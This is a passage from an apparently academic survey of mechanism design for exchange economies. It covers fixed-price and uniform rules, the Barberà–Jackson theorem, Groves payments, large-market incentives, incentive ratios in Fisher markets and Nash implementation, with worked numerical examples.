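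One more unit of x is now worth 1 unit of y to trader 1 and 4 units to trader 2. If trader 1 sold another 0.05 of x for 0.1 of y, its utility would rise from 0.61 to 0.62, and trader 2's would rise from 0.40 to 0.42. But if the rule added this trade whenever trader 1 reported a weight of 0.8, a trader with a weight of 0.75, who gets (0.75, 0.25) by reporting honestly, could claim 0.8 and get (0.75, 0.3).

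The loss depends on the price the designer fixes. With these weights the market-clearing price is 2.5. If the designer had fixed that price, the traders would have swapped 0.2 of x for 0.5 of y, which is efficient. The designer may base the price on past trades, other markets or a guess about tastes, but not on what these two traders report.

### Why the price cannot vary with the amount

A designer might try to improve on a fixed price by letting the price change as the traders swap more. Suppose the first 0.2 units of x cost 2 units of y each and any further units cost 0.5 each. Trader 1, with a weight of 0.8, wants to sell exactly 0.2 units. Trader 2 now has a weight of 0.3 and most prefers to buy 0.42 units, because the discount makes a large purchase attractive. Its utility also has a second, lower peak at 0.15 units.

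If trader 2 is honest, it can buy only the 0.2 units that trader 1 offers, all at the high price, and gets a utility of 0.432. If it claims to want only 0.15 units, its utility is 0.441. The rule is no longer strategy-proof, because the discount creates two peaks in trader 2's utility, with worse amounts between them.

A price that rises with the amount traded would cause the same problem for trader 1. Whatever one trader gives up, the other receives, so a path of trades that bows outwards from one trader's corner of the Edgeworth box bows inwards from the other's. Only a straight line guarantees both traders a single peak for all strictly convex preferences. Some curved paths also work if the designer can rule out the preferences that have two peaks along them.

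### Sharing the trades among many people

When there are several buyers and sellers, the total amount buyers want to buy at a fixed price usually differs from the total amount sellers want to sell. The side that wants to trade less is the short side of the market, and everyone on it can have their favourite amount. The rule must then ration the long side by dividing a given amount of trade among people with single-peaked preferences.

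Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, studied this kind of division. His solution was the uniform rule, which earlier divided 6 litres of wine among three people whose favourite amounts were 1, 3 and 4. In general, let pᵢ be person i's peak. Person i receives

- min(pᵢ, λ) if the peaks add up to at least the amount available, and
- max(pᵢ, λ) if they add up to less.

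The number λ is the same for everyone and makes the shares add up to the total. In the wine example, λ was the cap of 2.5 litres. If the three people had to finish 9 litres, λ would be a floor of 2, and they would get 2, 3 and 4 litres.

The rule is efficient because everyone is on the same side of their peak. In a shortage nobody gets more than they want, so giving one person more means taking some from another who would rather keep it. Sharing in proportion to the reported peaks is also efficient if everyone is honest, but people can gain by exaggerating. With 6 litres to share, the person who wants 3 would get 2.25 by reporting honestly and 3 by claiming to want 5.

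Sprumont proved that only the uniform rule is efficient, strategy-proof and anonymous when people may have any continuous single-peaked preferences. *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* (Weymark, 1999) shows that this remains true on any larger domain of single-peaked preferences. According to *Trade rules for uncleared markets* (Kıbrıs and Küçükşenel, 2005), the result also holds with no-envy in place of anonymity.

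On a price line, "efficient" means only that no other trades at the same price would be better for everyone. In the two-trader example, swapping 0.2 units is efficient in this sense, although both traders would gain from a further trade at a price of 2.

Kıbrıs and Küçükşenel study markets where buyers and sellers are separate groups and the price is fixed, as often happens in health care and education. Their rules set the volume of trade at the median of total demand, total supply and a fixed number, and then apply the uniform rule on each side. If patients want 100 treatments, hospitals want to provide 80 and the fixed number is 90, the hospitals must provide 90. Such a rule can be strategy-proof and efficient at the given price. If everyone may refuse to trade, however, the only efficient and strategy-proof rules are those that set the volume at the smaller of total demand and total supply,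 so that the short side gets what it wants.

### Barberà and Jackson's theorem

In 1995 Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson showed that trade in fixed proportions is essentially all that strategy-proofness allows. Their traders own some of every good and may have any continuous, increasing and strictly convex preferences. Tierney (2021), in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, restates the theorem for two goods and traders with equal endowments. It assumes that the rule is

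- strategy-proof and individually rational,
- anonymous, so that traders' names don't matter,
- non-bossy, and
- tie-free, which for convex preferences means that a trader is indifferent between two reports only if both give it the same bundle.

Every such rule for n traders has a list of at most n − 1 prices, set in advance. For any set of reports, everyone trades at the same price from this list, and the uniform rule rations the long side. The price depends on how many traders want to buy x, and it never falls as that number rises. The original theorem also covers more than two goods, which trade in fixed proportions, such as two units of one good and one of another for three of a third.

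For example, let three traders each own one unit of each good. The rule sets a price of 1 when there is one buyer at that price and a price of 2 when there are two buyers at that price. Suppose the traders' Cobb–Douglas weights on x are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.45. At a price of 1, trader 1 wants to buy 0.4 units of x, trader 2 wants to sell 0.6 and trader 3 wants to sell 0.1. There is one buyer, so the price is 1. Trader 1 buys 0.4, and the uniform rule caps each seller's sales at 0.3, so trader 2 sells 0.3 and trader 3 sells 0.1.

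If trader 3 has a weight of 0.8 instead, trader 3 becomes a buyer and the price rises to 2. Trader 1 wants to buy only 0.05 units and trader 3 wants to buy 0.2, so trader 2 sells 0.25.

Trader 3 can influence the price, but not to its advantage, because it sells at 1 and would have to buy at 2. Someone who wants to sell at the low price would not want to buy at the high one. If the prices were reversed, trader 3 could sell at 2 or buy at 1, and it might prefer both to its endowment. Its options would then bend inwards, as they did for the buyer with the quantity discount.

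Tierney notes that these rules can change the outcome abruptly when the price changes. When trader 3's weight is just below 0.5, trader 3 sells almost nothing and trader 1 buys 0.4 units at a price of 1. When the weight is just above 2/3, trader 3 buys almost nothing and trader 1 buys only 0.05 units at a price of 2. Somewhere between these weights, the other two traders' bundles must jump. To avoid such jumps, a rule has to bring every trader back to its endowment before the price changes, which wastes even more gains from trade.

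Tierney reached nearly the same rules from a different starting point. Nobody can write out a complete preference, so Tierney required each trader's message to consist of finitely many numbers. Suppose a rule for two goods meets this requirement, is continuous, anonymous, individually rational and strategy-proof, and doesn't let people who don't trade affect those who do. Then it again uses at most n − 1 price lines. If the rule rations the long side uniformly, traders only have to report how much they want to trade at each price, but some other rules in Tierney's class need more information.

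One design in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (2026) uses the same idea to assign tasks. The designer fixes the price of each task in a fictional currency, people state which assignments they want at those prices, and the designer carries out only the swaps that are compatible with one another.

### What happens as the number of traders grows

Jackson and Barbera found that the rules remain inefficient even in the limit as the economy grows, although a larger economy can use more prices, which might seem to let a rule get close to the market-clearing price.

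An example with equal endowments of one unit of each good shows the difficulty. Suppose the price is 1 whenever exactly half the traders want to buy x at that price, and compare two economies:

| Weights on x, half the traders each | Each buyer wants | Each seller wants to sell | Market-clearing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.86 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.54 |

In both economies, half the traders are buyers, so the rule uses the same price, although x is scarce in the first and plentiful in the second. Everyone trades 0.2 units in both. In the first economy, this leaves each buyer willing to give 6 units of y for another unit of x, while each seller would accept anything above 1. Copying every trader a thousand times changes none of these numbers.

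### The cost of a fixed price

*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) determines exactly how much welfare a fixed price can lose in the worst case, which the theorem doesn't measure. It covers the simplest market, in which a seller owns one item, a buyer may want it, and both have quasi-linear preferences. Their values for the item are independent, and the designer knows the probability distribution of each value but not the values themselves. The designer posts one price, and the item changes hands only if both accept.

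If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a price of 0.5 achieves 75% of the possible gains from trade. Welfare, the expected value of the item to whoever ends up with it, is about 94% of what it would be if the item always went to the person who values it more.

Lin and colleagues proved that the best posted price always achieves at least 73.8% of the maximum welfare and that no higher guarantee is possible. In the worst cases, the seller's value is spread over a wide range, and the buyer usually has a moderate value but has a tiny chance of an enormous one. The seller would often refuse a low price, and the buyer would usually refuse a high one.

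Welfare includes what the item was already worth to the seller, which makes the guarantee look better than it would for gains from trade alone. For those gains, no fixed fraction is safe:

| Possible gains from trade, relative to the item's expected value to the seller | Share of the gains that the best price guarantees |
|---|---|
| Equal | 54% |
| One tenth | 36% |
| One hundredth | 26% |

No other strategy-proof mechanism has a better welfare guarantee if participation is voluntary and the seller always receives exactly what the buyer pays. Apart from cases with probability zero, every such mechanism amounts to posting a price, which may be chosen at random. For trade of one item for money, this result is the counterpart of Barberà and Jackson's theorem.

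Efficiency is harder to achieve when more than one unit can be traded. With two units and one common price, Lin and colleagues give an example in which no price achieves even 72.91% of the possible welfare. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (2017) shows that when a buyer and a seller can trade two or more items at given prices, no rule can both reward honesty and always choose efficiently among the trades that both would accept.

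### The uniform rule with several goods

When three or more goods have fixed prices, each trader chooses from a plane rather than a line. Bonifacio points out that strictly convex preferences restricted to such a set are multidimensional single-peaked. This means that each trader has one best bundle and prefers any change that moves the amount of one or more goods towards the amount in that bundle and leaves the others the same.

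The natural extension applies the uniform rule to each good separately. In Bonifacio's example, three people share 12 units of one good and 15 of another:

| | Favourite bundle | Bundle received |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Person 2 | (4, 7) | (4, 7) |
| Person 3 | (8, 4) | (6, 4) |

The first good is scarce, so its λ is a cap of 6. The second is in excess supply, so its λ is a floor of 4.

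This rule is still strategy-proof, but it is no longer efficient. Suppose two people share 18 units of one good and 12 of another, and each would like more than half of both. The rule gives each of them (9, 6). One may prefer (7.5, 7.5) and the other (10.5, 4.5), but the rule doesn't allow this exchange because it divides each good separately. Pablo Amorós showed in 2002 that for two people with these preferences, every efficient and strategy-proof rule is dictatorial.

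Bonifacio therefore asks whether another strategy-proof rule dominates the uniform rule, meaning that it is at least as good for everyone in every case and better for someone in some case. No such rule exists among those in which each person's bundle depends on their own preference only through its peak. Among these rules, the uniform rule is also the only undominated one that satisfies equal treatment and a monotonicity condition. Under that condition, if a person's new report gives them at least as much of a good as before, nobody else may get more of it.

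The restriction to peaks matters a lot for ordinary exchange. People with classical preferences all have the same peak, the total endowment, so the rule gives everyone an equal share. Letting two people trade from equal shares at a fixed price is also strategy-proof, and it makes both better off whenever they want to trade in opposite directions. Bonifacio's comparison excludes this fixed-price rule because it uses information about preferences beyond their peaks.

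Even with one good, the uniform rule depends on preferences being single-peaked, so that an agent always prefers an amount closer to their ideal over one further away on the same side. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* describes farmers who lose a subsidy if their share of irrigation water falls within a certain band. A farmer may then prefer a smaller share to a larger one that is closer to their ideal amount.

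Suppose two farmers share 10 units of water. Farmer 1's best amount is 8, but farmer 1 loses a subsidy if it receives between 4 and 6 units, and prefers 3 units to 5. Farmer 2's best amount is 7. The uniform rule gives each farmer 5 units if both report their best amounts truthfully. If farmer 1 instead claims that its best amount is 3, it gets 3 and is better off. More generally, if people may have any preference with a unique best amount, no efficient and strategy-proof rule always gives everyone a share they like at least as much as an equal share.

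### Paying for honesty with money

A designer can also divide one good efficiently and give up some money instead. Suppose two traders have the earlier utilities θ√x + y, where y works like money, and each starts with half a unit of each good. The designer divides x to maximize its total reported value, which is S = √(θ₁² + θ₂²) when the reports are honest.

Groves payments, named after the economist Theodore Groves, make each trader care about this total. Suppose trader 1 pays

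1/8 + θ₂² − θ₂²/S,

and trader 2 pays the same amount with θ₁ in place of θ₂. The term θ₂²/S is what trader 2's share of x is worth to trader 2. After the payment, trader 1 therefore gains the value of x to both traders, minus 1/8 + θ₂², which its report cannot change. It does best by helping the designer maximize the total, which requires an honest report.

Together, the payments add up to

S² − S + 1/4 = (S − 1/2)².

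This is never negative, so the scheme needs no subsidy. If the values are 0.3 and 0.4, S is exactly 1/2, and the payments balance because trader 1 receives the 0.035 units of y that trader 2 pays. If both values are 0.3, each trader pays about 0.003, and the designer must destroy the y or give it to an outsider, because returning it to the traders would change their incentives.

Goswami and colleagues showed that no payments can balance throughout any range of values, so other Groves payments only move the waste to different cases. The payments above also violate individual rationality when both values are 0.3, because each trader pays a little and gets no extra x.

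The benefit can be small as well. If the values are 0.3 and 0.4, leaving each trader with half of the x would lose only about 0.005 in total value. The payments avoid this loss, but they waste about 0.006 when both values are 0.3, while equal shares would then waste nothing. The scheme also works well only when S is close to 1/2, so the designer needs a good guess about the traders' tastes, as with a fixed price.

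### Paying for honesty with goods

Without money, a rule can withhold some of the goods. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) proposed a partial allocation mechanism in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* for people whose utility doubles when their bundle doubles. Nobody owns the goods beforehand, so there is no participation condition.

The mechanism starts with the division that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities. For linear utilities, this is the competitive equilibrium that results when everyone has the same income, as *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) explains. Each person then keeps only a fraction of their bundle, and the designer discards the rest. Person i's fraction is

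(product of the others' utilities) / (product of the others' utilities if i were absent).

The more person i's presence lowers the others' utilities, the smaller the fraction person i keeps. Person i's final utility is this fraction times the utility of the original bundle, so it equals the product of all the utilities divided by a number that person i cannot influence. An honest report maximizes this product, so it is best for person i, much as with Groves payments.

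With Cobb–Douglas weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and one unit of each good, the initial division gives person 1 the bundle (0.62, 0.29), with a utility of 0.53, and person 2 the bundle (0.38, 0.71), with a utility of 0.52. Person 1 then keeps about 52% of their bundle and person 2 about 53%, so each ends with a utility of 0.28. An equal split, which is also strategy-proof, would give each a utility of 0.5.

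The mechanism works better in larger groups with different tastes. If ten people each want a different good, each gets and keeps all of that good, because nobody's presence reduces what the others get. An equal split would give each person only a tenth of it. If the ten people have identical tastes, each keeps only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of an equal share.

This fraction falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368, as the group grows. Cole and colleagues proved that everyone gets at least 1/e of the utility they would have had in the initial division, whatever the group's size and tastes. They also proved that no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee everyone more than half of that utility, even when all utilities are linear.

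For goods that many people want, they designed another mechanism that gives each person part of a single good. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* describes a better mechanism they found for two people. This mechanism runs the partial allocation mechanism and a second strategy-proof mechanism, then uses whichever result has the higher total utility. Honesty remains best, although choosing between two strategy-proof mechanisms in this way could easily create new reasons to lie. The result always has at least two thirds of the greatest possible total utility.

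## Large markets, where the gain from misreporting shrinks

Fixed-price rules waste gains from trade no matter how many traders there are. The competitive rule is efficient if everyone reports truthfully, but traders can gain by misreporting. That gain usually shrinks as the market grows, because one report among many barely moves the price.

### Copies of the same two traders

Take the Cobb–Douglas economy in which both traders have a weight of 1/2 on each good, and copy each trader k times. There are now k sellers who each own a unit of x, and k buyers who each own a unit of y. Suppose one seller reports a weight of a on x and everyone else is honest. The liar keeps a units of x, the other sellers keep half a unit each, and each buyer spends half a unit of y on x. With the price of y at 1, the market clears when

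a + (k − 1)/2 + k/(2p) = k, which gives p = k/(k + 1 − 2a).

The liar sells 1 − a units at this price, so its true utility is √(a(1 − a)p), compared with 0.5 for an honest report. The table shows its best lie, and also what happens if it reports 0.9, which raised its utility by 34% in the two-trader economy:

| Copies of each trader | Best report | Resulting price | Gain from the best lie | Effect of reporting 0.9 |
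|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close to 1 | very high | up to 41% | +34% |
| 2 | 0.634 | 1.155 | 3.5% | −23% |
| 10 | 0.525 | 1.005 | 0.13% | −37% |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 1.00005 | 0.001% | −40% |

Most of the fall in the gain from misreporting comes from adding a second seller. The buyers together always trade k/2 units of y for x, and the sellers divide this y in proportion to how much x each of them sells. A lone seller gets all of it even if it sells almost no x, but when there are two sellers, one that holds back most of its x loses most of the y to the other.

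After that, the gain falls roughly as 1/k². Let the liar report 1/2 + d. Selling the wrong amount costs it something proportional to d², because half a unit was its best amount at the honest price. The higher price brings a benefit proportional to d/k. For small d, the square of its utility is about

1/4 − d² + d/(2k).

The best d is therefore about 1/(4k), and the gain is about 1/(8k²) of the trader's utility from reporting honestly. With ten times as many traders, the best misreport is about a tenth as large and the gain is about a hundredth as large.

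A seller can also lose by overestimating its influence. Its best misreport with two copies is 0.634, but if it reports that when there are ten copies, its utility falls by 2.3%. The best misreport with ten copies would have raised its utility by 0.13%.

If all traders may lie but can report only Cobb–Douglas weights, there is an equilibrium in which each reports a weight of k/(2k − 1) on the good it owns, where k is the number of copies. With two copies, everyone trades a third of a unit instead of half a unit, and utility falls from 0.5 to 0.471. With ten copies, everyone trades 0.474 units, and utility falls by only 0.14%. *Convergence to Price-Taking Behavior in a Simple Market* (Rustichini 1990) finds similar rates where traders do not know one another's tastes. In every symmetric equilibrium of that market, the misreports shrink at least as fast as 1/m and their effect at least as fast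 as 1/m², where m measures the size of the market.

### When one trader can still move the price

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) proved the general theorem in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*. If the economy grows by copying its traders, as in the example, the most one trader can gain by misreporting its demand goes to zero. If it grows in some other way, the gain still goes to zero provided that the economies approach a limit at which the equilibrium price correspondence is continuous. This correspondence assigns to each economy all its market-clearing prices. It is continuous at an economy if a small enough change in the mix of traders shifts those prices only slightly, without removing any or creating new ones far away.

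Without this condition, one trader can affect the outcome in a market of any size. Suppose again that k sellers each own one unit of x and k buyers each own one unit of y. Every trader values the first half unit of x at 1.5 units of y per unit, and any further x at 0.5 units of y per unit. At any price between 0.5 and 1.5, each trader wants exactly half a unit of x, so every price in this range clears the market.

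If one seller has an extra 0.01 units of x, there is too much x at every price between 0.5 and 1.5, so the price falls to 0.5, where traders are willing to hold more. An honest seller with one unit ends up with 0.5 units of x and 0.25 units of y, worth 1 in total. If this seller claims to want 0.52 units of x instead of 0.5, x becomes scarce and the price jumps to 1.5, which raises the value of the seller's bundle to about 1.48.

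The number of traders makes no difference, because 0.02 units are always enough to tip the balance between supply and demand. If every seller had an extra 0.01 units, 100 sellers would have a whole unit too much, which is more than any one of them could hold back. When only one seller has the extra amount, it becomes negligible per head as the market grows, so the economies approach the perfectly balanced one. In that economy, a slight change in supply moves the price to one end of the range, and the condition fails. With smooth preferences, economies like this are exceptional.

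### A continuum of traders

Economists sometimes treat a very large market as a continuum of traders, like the points on a line. Any sizeable group of traders affects total demand, but a single trader does not and so cannot change the price.

Option sets help to show what this does to incentives. In the example with copies, a seller who reports a weight of a gets the bundle

(a, (1 − a)k/(k + 1 − 2a)).

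As k grows, the option set approaches the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is the price line at a price of 1. In a continuum, the option set is exactly this line, and the competitive rule gives the seller its favourite point on it. The rule is therefore strategy-proof for the same reason as a fixed-price rule, but its price clears the market.

All three of Hurwicz's conditions then hold at the same time. Peter Hammond studied this case in 1979. According to *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*, Hammond proved a version of the result for large exchange economies, as did Champsaur and Laroque (1982) and Jackson (1992), all building on the work of Postlewaite and Roberts.

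Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, explain why the designer has much more freedom in a continuum. With finitely many traders, a strategy-proof rule's choice for one list of reports limits its choice for any list that differs in a single trader's report, because that trader could switch between the two by misreporting. In a continuum, no single report changes the overall distribution of reports, so the designer can choose separately for each distribution. For example, a rule that takes a fifth of everyone's endowment, shares it out equally and then lets the market clear is efficient and strategy-proof, although it may leave some traders worse off than if they had not traded.

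Some authors also assume that the designer knows the distribution of tastes in advance, though not who has which tastes. Córdoba and Hammond find this assumption hard to believe when the information is private. Mas-Colell and Vives (1993) make it in *Implementation in Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, but they also require the rule to be continuous, so that results for a continuum are informative about large finite markets. They show that a continuous rule can produce competitive allocations with honesty as a dominant strategy if there are only two goods, if nobody buys less of a good when they become richer, or if every possible economy has a single competitive equilibrium.

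Hammond's later result on when strategy-proof exchange is possible suggests that price-taking is also necessary. In 1999 Louis Makowski, Joseph Ostroy and Uzi Segal gave a precise version for anonymous and continuous rules. If such a rule is efficient and strategy-proof, no trader's report can influence prices or anyone else's wealth, which is a strict form of perfect competition. A small economy can meet this requirement too. With two traders, the machine that turned x into y one for one met it by fixing the price. But in ordinary exchange among finitely many people with a wide range of possible tastes, somebody's report will move the price.

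### Back to finite markets

The exact impossibility therefore still holds as the market grows. Even with ten million traders, every efficient and strategy-proof rule for classical preferences gives everything to one trader. Only the gain from misreporting shrinks. Under the competitive rule, it is 0.001% in the example with 100 copies.

Giving up efficiency to keep exact strategy-proofness does not lead to the competitive outcome either, since fixed-price rules remain wasteful in the limit. Those rules are also anonymous and non-bossy, which leaves open whether a rule without these properties could do better. Córdoba and Hammond conjecture that, for general preferences, no individually rational and strategy-proof rule approaches the competitive outcome as the economy grows.

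They therefore designed a rule that is only approximately strategy-proof. It sets one trader aside and divides the others into two groups of about equal size. Each group trades at prices calculated from the other group's reports, so no trader in either group can influence the prices it faces. These prices don't exactly balance supply and demand, so the trader who was set aside absorbs the difference.

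If the traders are a random sample, the mismatch typically grows like the square root of their number. A small transaction fee can cover it, even if the fee per trader shrinks as the market grows. For a broad class of economies with smooth preferences, the probability that anyone can gain by lying tends to zero, and everyone except the balancing trader ends up close to the competitive outcome.

### Strategy-proofness in the large

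Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turned approximate honesty into a general test for market rules. The test is whether honest reporting is a dominant strategy for a trader who treats prices as beyond their control.

Formally, suppose the other traders' reports are independent random draws from some distribution m that gives every possible report a positive probability. A rule f is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such m and every ε > 0, there is a market size beyond which

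E[u(f(R, others))] ≥ E[u(f(R′, others))] − ε

for every true preference R and every false report R′. Here u is the trader's utility from its own bundle under R, and E denotes the average over the others' reports. Because the definition uses averages, the size of utility differences now matters, and not only their order.

Unlike ordinary strategy-proofness, this condition allows a trader to gain up to ε on average by lying, and to gain a lot against a few unlikely lists. But a trader doesn't need to know the distribution, because the condition has to hold for every distribution.

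To see why the competitive rule passes, suppose a seller with preference R considers reporting R′. If it reports honestly, it does not prefer the bundle of any seller with the same endowment who reports R′, because both choose from the same price line. If it lies, it gets the bundle such sellers get when there is one more report of R′ and one fewer of R. In a large random market, the number of R′ reports varies by much more than one, so this bundle is on average almost the same as before, and the seller gains almost nothing by lying.

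The argument works even when the price can jump. In the earlier example, suppose nobody has any extra x, and each trader wants either 0.4 or 0.6 units of it with equal probability. The price is 0.5 if the traders want less x in total than there is, and 1.5 if they want more. A seller who wants 0.4 but claims to want 0.6 can affect the price only if almost equal numbers of the other traders report 0.4 and 0.6. The probability of this is about 11% in a market of 200 traders and 1.1% in a market of 20,000.

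Some rules fail the test because they reward misreporting however large the market is. Suppose the winners in an auction of many identical items pay what they bid. A bidder who values an item at 10 and expects the lowest winning bid to be about 6 does better by bidding 6.50 than by bidding 10, even among a million others. If all the winners paid the same market-clearing price instead, bidding 10 would cost nothing extra. Azevedo and Budish recommend their condition, strategy-proofness in the large, as a second-best for market designers who cannot have exact strategy-proofness.

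### The largest possible gain

None of this limits what a trader can gain in a small market. In *Incentive ratio*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) look for such a limit in Fisher markets. Buyers in these markets have fixed budgets of money, which they can use only to buy from a fixed stock of goods at market-clearing prices. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a buyer can increase its utility by lying while the others' reports stay the same, across all markets of a given type.

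In one example, two buyers with equal budgets share one unit each of x and y. Buyer 1 has a Cobb–Douglas weight of 1/4 on x, and buyer 2 has a weight of 3/4. If both report honestly, buyer 1 gets 0.25 of x and 0.75 of y, for a utility of 0.570. If buyer 1 instead reports a weight of 1/2, it spends less on y, and the price of y falls because buyer 1 accounted for most of the spending on it. Buyer 1 then gets 0.4 of x and 0.67 of y, which raises its utility by 3%, to about 0.587.

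*Incentive ratios of Fisher markets*, by Chen, Deng and colleagues, showed that the factor is always below 2 for linear utilities. The later article extends the bound of 2 to buyers who never buy less of one good because another becomes more expensive, and to buyers who want goods in fixed proportions. For Cobb–Douglas utilities, the bound is e^(1/e), or about 1.44, the same as for two traders. None of these bounds can be lowered. If utilities can be piecewise linear, so that the value of extra units changes abruptly at certain amounts, there is no limit to how much a buyer can gain by lying.

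The Cobb–Douglas bound has a short proof. Let the buyer's budget be 1, its true weight on item j be αⱼ, and the others' spending on the item be Bⱼ. An honest buyer gets a fraction αⱼ/(αⱼ + Bⱼ) of the item, and a buyer who reports α′ⱼ gets α′ⱼ/(α′ⱼ + Bⱼ). Where it spends more, its amount grows by at most the factor α′ⱼ/αⱼ, because the extra money also raises the price. Where it spends less, its amount doesn't grow. Since the logarithm of a number z is never more than z/e,

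(α′ⱼ/αⱼ)^αⱼ ≤ e^(α′ⱼ/e).

The reported weights add up to 1, so multiplying these bounds over all the items gives e^(1/e).

A buyer can come close to this bound if nobody else wants the second item, because a token payment then buys all of it. For example, if the buyer's true weight on the first item is 1/e, or about 0.37, and many other people buy that item, the buyer can move nearly all its money to the first item, get about 2.7 times as much of it, and still have all of the second.

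This result would hold even if the first item had a million other buyers. Similarly, Chen, Deng and Zhang had earlier found that incentive ratios are insensitive to market size when buyers want goods in fixed proportions. Buyers have little to gain from lying when none of them takes a large share of any item. Suppose an honest Cobb–Douglas buyer gets at most 1% of each item. Even if the buyer stopped buying an item, the item's price would fall by at most 1%, because the others would spend as much on it as before. At the honest prices, any bundle the buyer could get by lying would therefore cost at most about 1% more than its budget, and could be worth only about 1% more. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games*, likewise found that a buyer's gain goes to zero under a large-market assumption.

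Exchange economies have no comparable limit in general, because a trader's income depends on prices that its report can change. Polak finds that gains can be unlimited for linear and fixed-proportions utilities, as in the earlier Cobb–Douglas case. Some of these gains depend less on lying than on how the rule chooses among several equilibria. Suppose trader 1 owns 0.99 units of x and 0.01 of y, trader 2 owns the reverse, and both want the two goods in equal amounts. Every price clears the market. Trader 1 gets half of everything at equal prices, but only about a hundredth if x is almost worthless. This counts as a fiftyfold gain because the measure compares the worst honest equilibrium with the best dishonest one. For Cobb–Douglas traders who all own some of every good, Polak finds that the factor cannot exceed the number of goods, provided somebody always demands each good.

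### Small gains and bad equilibria

In a large economy, a trader usually gains little by lying, but a Nash equilibrium can still be far from the competitive outcome. Postlewaite and Schmeidler call this a serious defect of the game in which traders report demand functions.

Thomson's result that bad equilibria survive copying is an example. Suppose the 100 sellers and 100 buyers with true weights of 1/2 each trade only 0.1 units at a price of 1. Each has a utility of 0.3, instead of the 0.5 they would have with honest reports. A seller would like to sell more at this price. But suppose the other 199 reports imply that a 10% fall in the price of x would lead those traders to take only about 0.011 more units in total. A seller who offers this much more earns 10% less per unit on everything it sells, so its utility falls slightly. With honest reports, the same fall in price would lead the others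 to take about 5.6 more units.

One trader in 200 can have a large effect on the price if the others' reported demands hardly respond to price. For this effect to stay large as the number of copies grows, the total response must stay this small, so the response per trader must approach zero. In the limit, a whole range of prices would clear the market according to the reports. Postlewaite and Roberts exclude this case with their continuity condition, so their theorem is compatible with the bad equilibria.

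These equilibria require traders to make reports that offset one another almost exactly and to adjust them to the size of the market. A seller who is unsure what the others will report, and thinks they may respond to prices in the ordinary way, has little reason to hold back supply.

Mas-Colell and Vives give conditions that exclude bad equilibria in large markets. Suppose a continuous rule produces only competitive allocations when there is a continuum of traders, even when traders lie. A finite number of traders, whose characteristics are drawn independently from a known distribution, then play the game that this rule defines. If there are enough traders, every equilibrium in which they respond to that distribution produces a nearly efficient allocation with probability close to one.

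One of their applications is a cartel whose manager doesn't know the member firms' costs. The manager gives each firm an equal duty to produce and an equal share of the monopoly revenue. He then asks the firms for their costs and reallocates the duties at the price that would clear a market for them. Firms with high costs pay others to take over part of their duties. This market has a single equilibrium whatever costs the firms report, so with a continuum of firms, honesty is a dominant strategy. With a large finite number, the cartel comes close to the monopoly outcome with high probability, even if some firms misreport their costs.

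## Weaker demands than truth-telling as a dominant strategy

With only a few traders, each report can move the price, so Hurwicz's three conditions still conflict. A designer can keep efficiency and individual rationality and weaken the incentive condition. Under Nash equilibrium, each trader's message only has to be best against the messages the others actually send. Under Bayesian equilibrium, it has to be best on average, given the probabilities of the other traders' characteristics.

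### What a game can achieve in Nash equilibrium

A designer can easily make honesty a Nash equilibrium if the traders know one another's preferences. Suppose the designer asks each of three traders to report everyone's preferences and ignores a single report that differs from the other two. No trader can change the outcome alone when all three tell the truth or when all three tell the same lie, so both are equilibria. In *The Theory of Implementation*, Corchón (2007) gives the example of a firm that asks its workers whether they are fit for hard work. It is an equilibrium for all of them to say they are unfit.

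Economists therefore usually set a stricter test. A game implements a rule in Nash equilibrium if every equilibrium leads to a division the rule selects, and every division the rule selects results from some equilibrium. In this literature a rule may select several divisions for the same economy, as the competitive rule does when more than one price clears the market. The game in which traders report their demands fails the test for the competitive rule because most of its equilibria are inefficient.

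In 1977 Eric Maskin found a condition, now called Maskin monotonicity, that every implementable rule must satisfy. Suppose a rule selects the division *a*, and then the traders' preferences change. The rule must still select *a* if, for every trader, each feasible bundle that was no better than the trader's bundle in *a* is still no better.

The proof starts with equilibrium messages that lead to *a* under the old preferences. Any bundle a trader could get by changing only their own message was no better than their bundle in *a*, so it is still no better under the new preferences. The same messages are therefore still an equilibrium, and the rule must still select *a*.

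For rules that always select a single division, requiring only Nash equilibrium often makes no additional rules possible. Laffont and Maskin restate a theorem by Dasgupta and colleagues that on a rich domain, such as all classical preferences, every such rule that satisfies Maskin monotonicity is strategy-proof. To see why, suppose honesty leads to division a, while a lie by trader 1 leads to division b, which trader 1 prefers. A rich domain contains a third preference in which a ranks no lower against any other division than it does under the true preference, and b ranks no lower than it does under the false one. If trader 1 reported this third preference, monotonicity would require the rule to select both a and b, which is impossible because the rule selects only one division.

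By Momi's 2020 theorem, such a rule gives everything to one trader if it is also efficient. Requiring only Nash equilibrium therefore avoids this result only if the rule can select several divisions or the domain is not rich. Two-good Cobb–Douglas preferences form a domain that is not rich. None of them is a monotonic transformation of another, so the competitive rule satisfies Maskin's condition there even though traders can manipulate it.

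### The constrained competitive rule

On the full classical domain, the competitive rule nearly satisfies Maskin's condition. In a competitive equilibrium, no trader can afford a bundle it prefers to its own. If that is still true after preferences change, the allocation is still competitive. The rule can fail the condition because a trader may be able to afford more of a good than exists, and the condition compares only feasible bundles.

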